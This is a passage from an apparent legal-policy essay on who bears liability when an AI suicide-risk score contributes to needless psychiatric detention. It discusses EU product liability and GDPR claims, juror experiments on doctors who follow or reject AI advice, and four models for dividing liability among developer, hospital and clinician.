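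If he develops post-traumatic stress disorder and a doctor certifies it, however, he could claim for therapy and for earnings he loses because of the disorder, and for suffering if national law allows it. A claim for the job he lost during the 72 hours is more doubtful, because he lost it through the detention rather than the disorder. Harm from forced medication fits the directive much better. If defective software recommended ten times the proper dose and the drug damaged his heart, the damage would plainly be a personal injury.

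Data protection law may fill part of the gap. Under the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage, including distress, from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation, and keeping inaccurate data can be a breach. The patient would sue the hospital, which controlled the record. This may be his most practical claim in an EU country, because he can prove the false entry from the file.

#### Proving a defect

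The directive makes it considerably easier to sue for patients who do have an injury. If a patient shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with measures to protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or its role in the harm was likely. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

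The directive's preamble names AI systems and refers to damage that software causes "through its execution", so a developer would have a weak argument that a risk score is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. A better defence in the invented case is that the program worked correctly on false data. The patient would reply that mismatched records are foreseeable in any hospital, so a safe program would have compared the dates of birth.

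If the developer's defective product injures a patient, the developer must compensate the patient in full, even if the psychiatrist or the hospital was also at fault. It may then try to recover a share from them under national law. It also cannot use its contract with the hospital to exclude its liability to patients.

#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to Madeira and colleagues, it would have allowed courts to order disclosure and, in some circumstances, to presume that a breach of duty had caused the harm. This might have helped patients sue hospitals over the careless use of a system that was not itself defective. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Commission announced the withdrawal in its programme for 2025, because it foresaw no agreement,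 and formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the AI Act regulates AI systems and does not compensate patients who have been harmed. For now, fault-based claims depend on each country's law.

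### How liability affects the decision to detain

Doctors may face a lawsuit, an inquiry and newspaper coverage if they release a patient who then dies, but they usually face no consequences for holding someone needlessly for three days.

Suppose a psychiatrist thinks a patient has a 1% chance of coming to serious harm if she releases him. Suppose also that half of such harms lead to a claim against her, but only one needless hold in 1,000 does. The burden on her, in money and worry, is 100 units for a claim over a release and 10 for a claim over a hold.

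- Expected cost of release: 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5
- Expected cost of a hold: 0.99 × 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.01

On these invented figures, a hold would cost her about 50 times less than a release. If she considered only her own interests, she would hold any patient whose risk was above about 1 in 5,000. Such caution may not protect patients, since detention seems to have harmed those in Allegheny County whose cases were borderline.

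Madeira and colleagues cite a national survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported defensive practices under legal pressure. That pressure may be unusually strong in Italy, where the law may hold psychiatrists responsible for some of what their patients do. A further analysis linked defensive practice to being younger, less experienced and female. Having faced a complaint was not the main difference, so fear of a claim seems to affect even doctors who have never faced one.

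#### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

Experiments with potential jurors suggest that a score can add to this pressure. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose and chose one that harmed the patient. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgment of the doctor.

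Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with about 73% when an AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. Participants were not clearly more lenient when the AI had missed the bleed too. Telling them how often the AI was wrong made them less likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with it, at least in the brain-bleed case.

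Neither experiment involved detention, and people reading a story online do not deliberate as a jury does. But the radiologist's position is quite similar to that of a psychiatrist who releases a patient despite a high score. If the patient then kills himself, his family's lawyer will show the jury the score. The psychiatrist should therefore record the tool's error rate as well as her own reasons for the release. No comparable experiment seems to have tested how jurors judge a doctor who followed a high score and held someone needlessly, the question that matters most for the man in the invented case.

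#### Four ways to divide liability

Madeira and colleagues compare four models of liability, adapting a scheme from Bottomley and Thaldar's *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* (2023). The last column applies each model to the decision to detain.

| Model | Who bears the cost | Likely effect on the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The clinician is partly protected for reasonably following a validated system | Detain when the score is high, release when it is low |
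| Deviance | The clinician, because AI is only a tool | Detain whenever in doubt, especially against a high score |
| Layered | Developer, hospital and clinician, each for what they control | Follow the examination and record the reasons |
| No-fault | An insurer or compensation fund | Less fear of either choice, but less legal reason for care |

The reliance model would have protected the psychiatrist in the hypothetical case if the hospital had validated the score. It would also protect a doctor who sent a suicidal patient home because the patient's score was low. Madeira and colleagues reject the model mainly because it rewards people for deferring to software. In a hospital with a low threshold, it would increase detentions.

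Under the deviance model, the psychiatrist would be liable for an error that the hospital and developer were better placed to prevent, which would make the moral crumple zone a legal rule. The risk of liability might at least make doctors sceptical of software. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024), an Italian article, argues that fear of liability already pushes doctors towards standard care and away from AI recommendations. In psychiatry, however, the cautious course is often detention, so a doctor might ignore a low risk score but be afraid to ignore a high one.

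Madeira and colleagues favour the layered model. If a hospital requires doctors to use an opaque suicide tool that it never tested, they would look first at the hospital. If a tool is transparent, tested and used as intended, the clinician remains responsible for applying it to the patient. This is the fairest of the four models, but a patient detained for three days may have to sue three defendants, each of whom will blame the others, and the claim may be worth less than it costs to bring. It would be better to let the patient recover full damages from the hospital, which chose the system and holds the records, and leave the hospital to pursue the developer.

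The no-fault model would pay the patient fastest. But a hospital that faces no consequences might keep using a bad score, so Madeira and colleagues would combine the model with regulation and a right to recover money from whoever was at fault.

Under all of these models, a needless hold costs the hospital little unless the patient brings a claim. A fixed payment for each day of any hold that a review finds groundless would change that. Germany already pays people wrongly imprisoned in criminal cases a fixed daily sum, set at €75 in 2020, on top of compensation for their financial losses. The hospital should pay rather than the doctor, so that the doctor has no personal financial reason to release a dangerous patient. The reviewers must be independent of the hospital, or it could save money by finding that every hold was justified.
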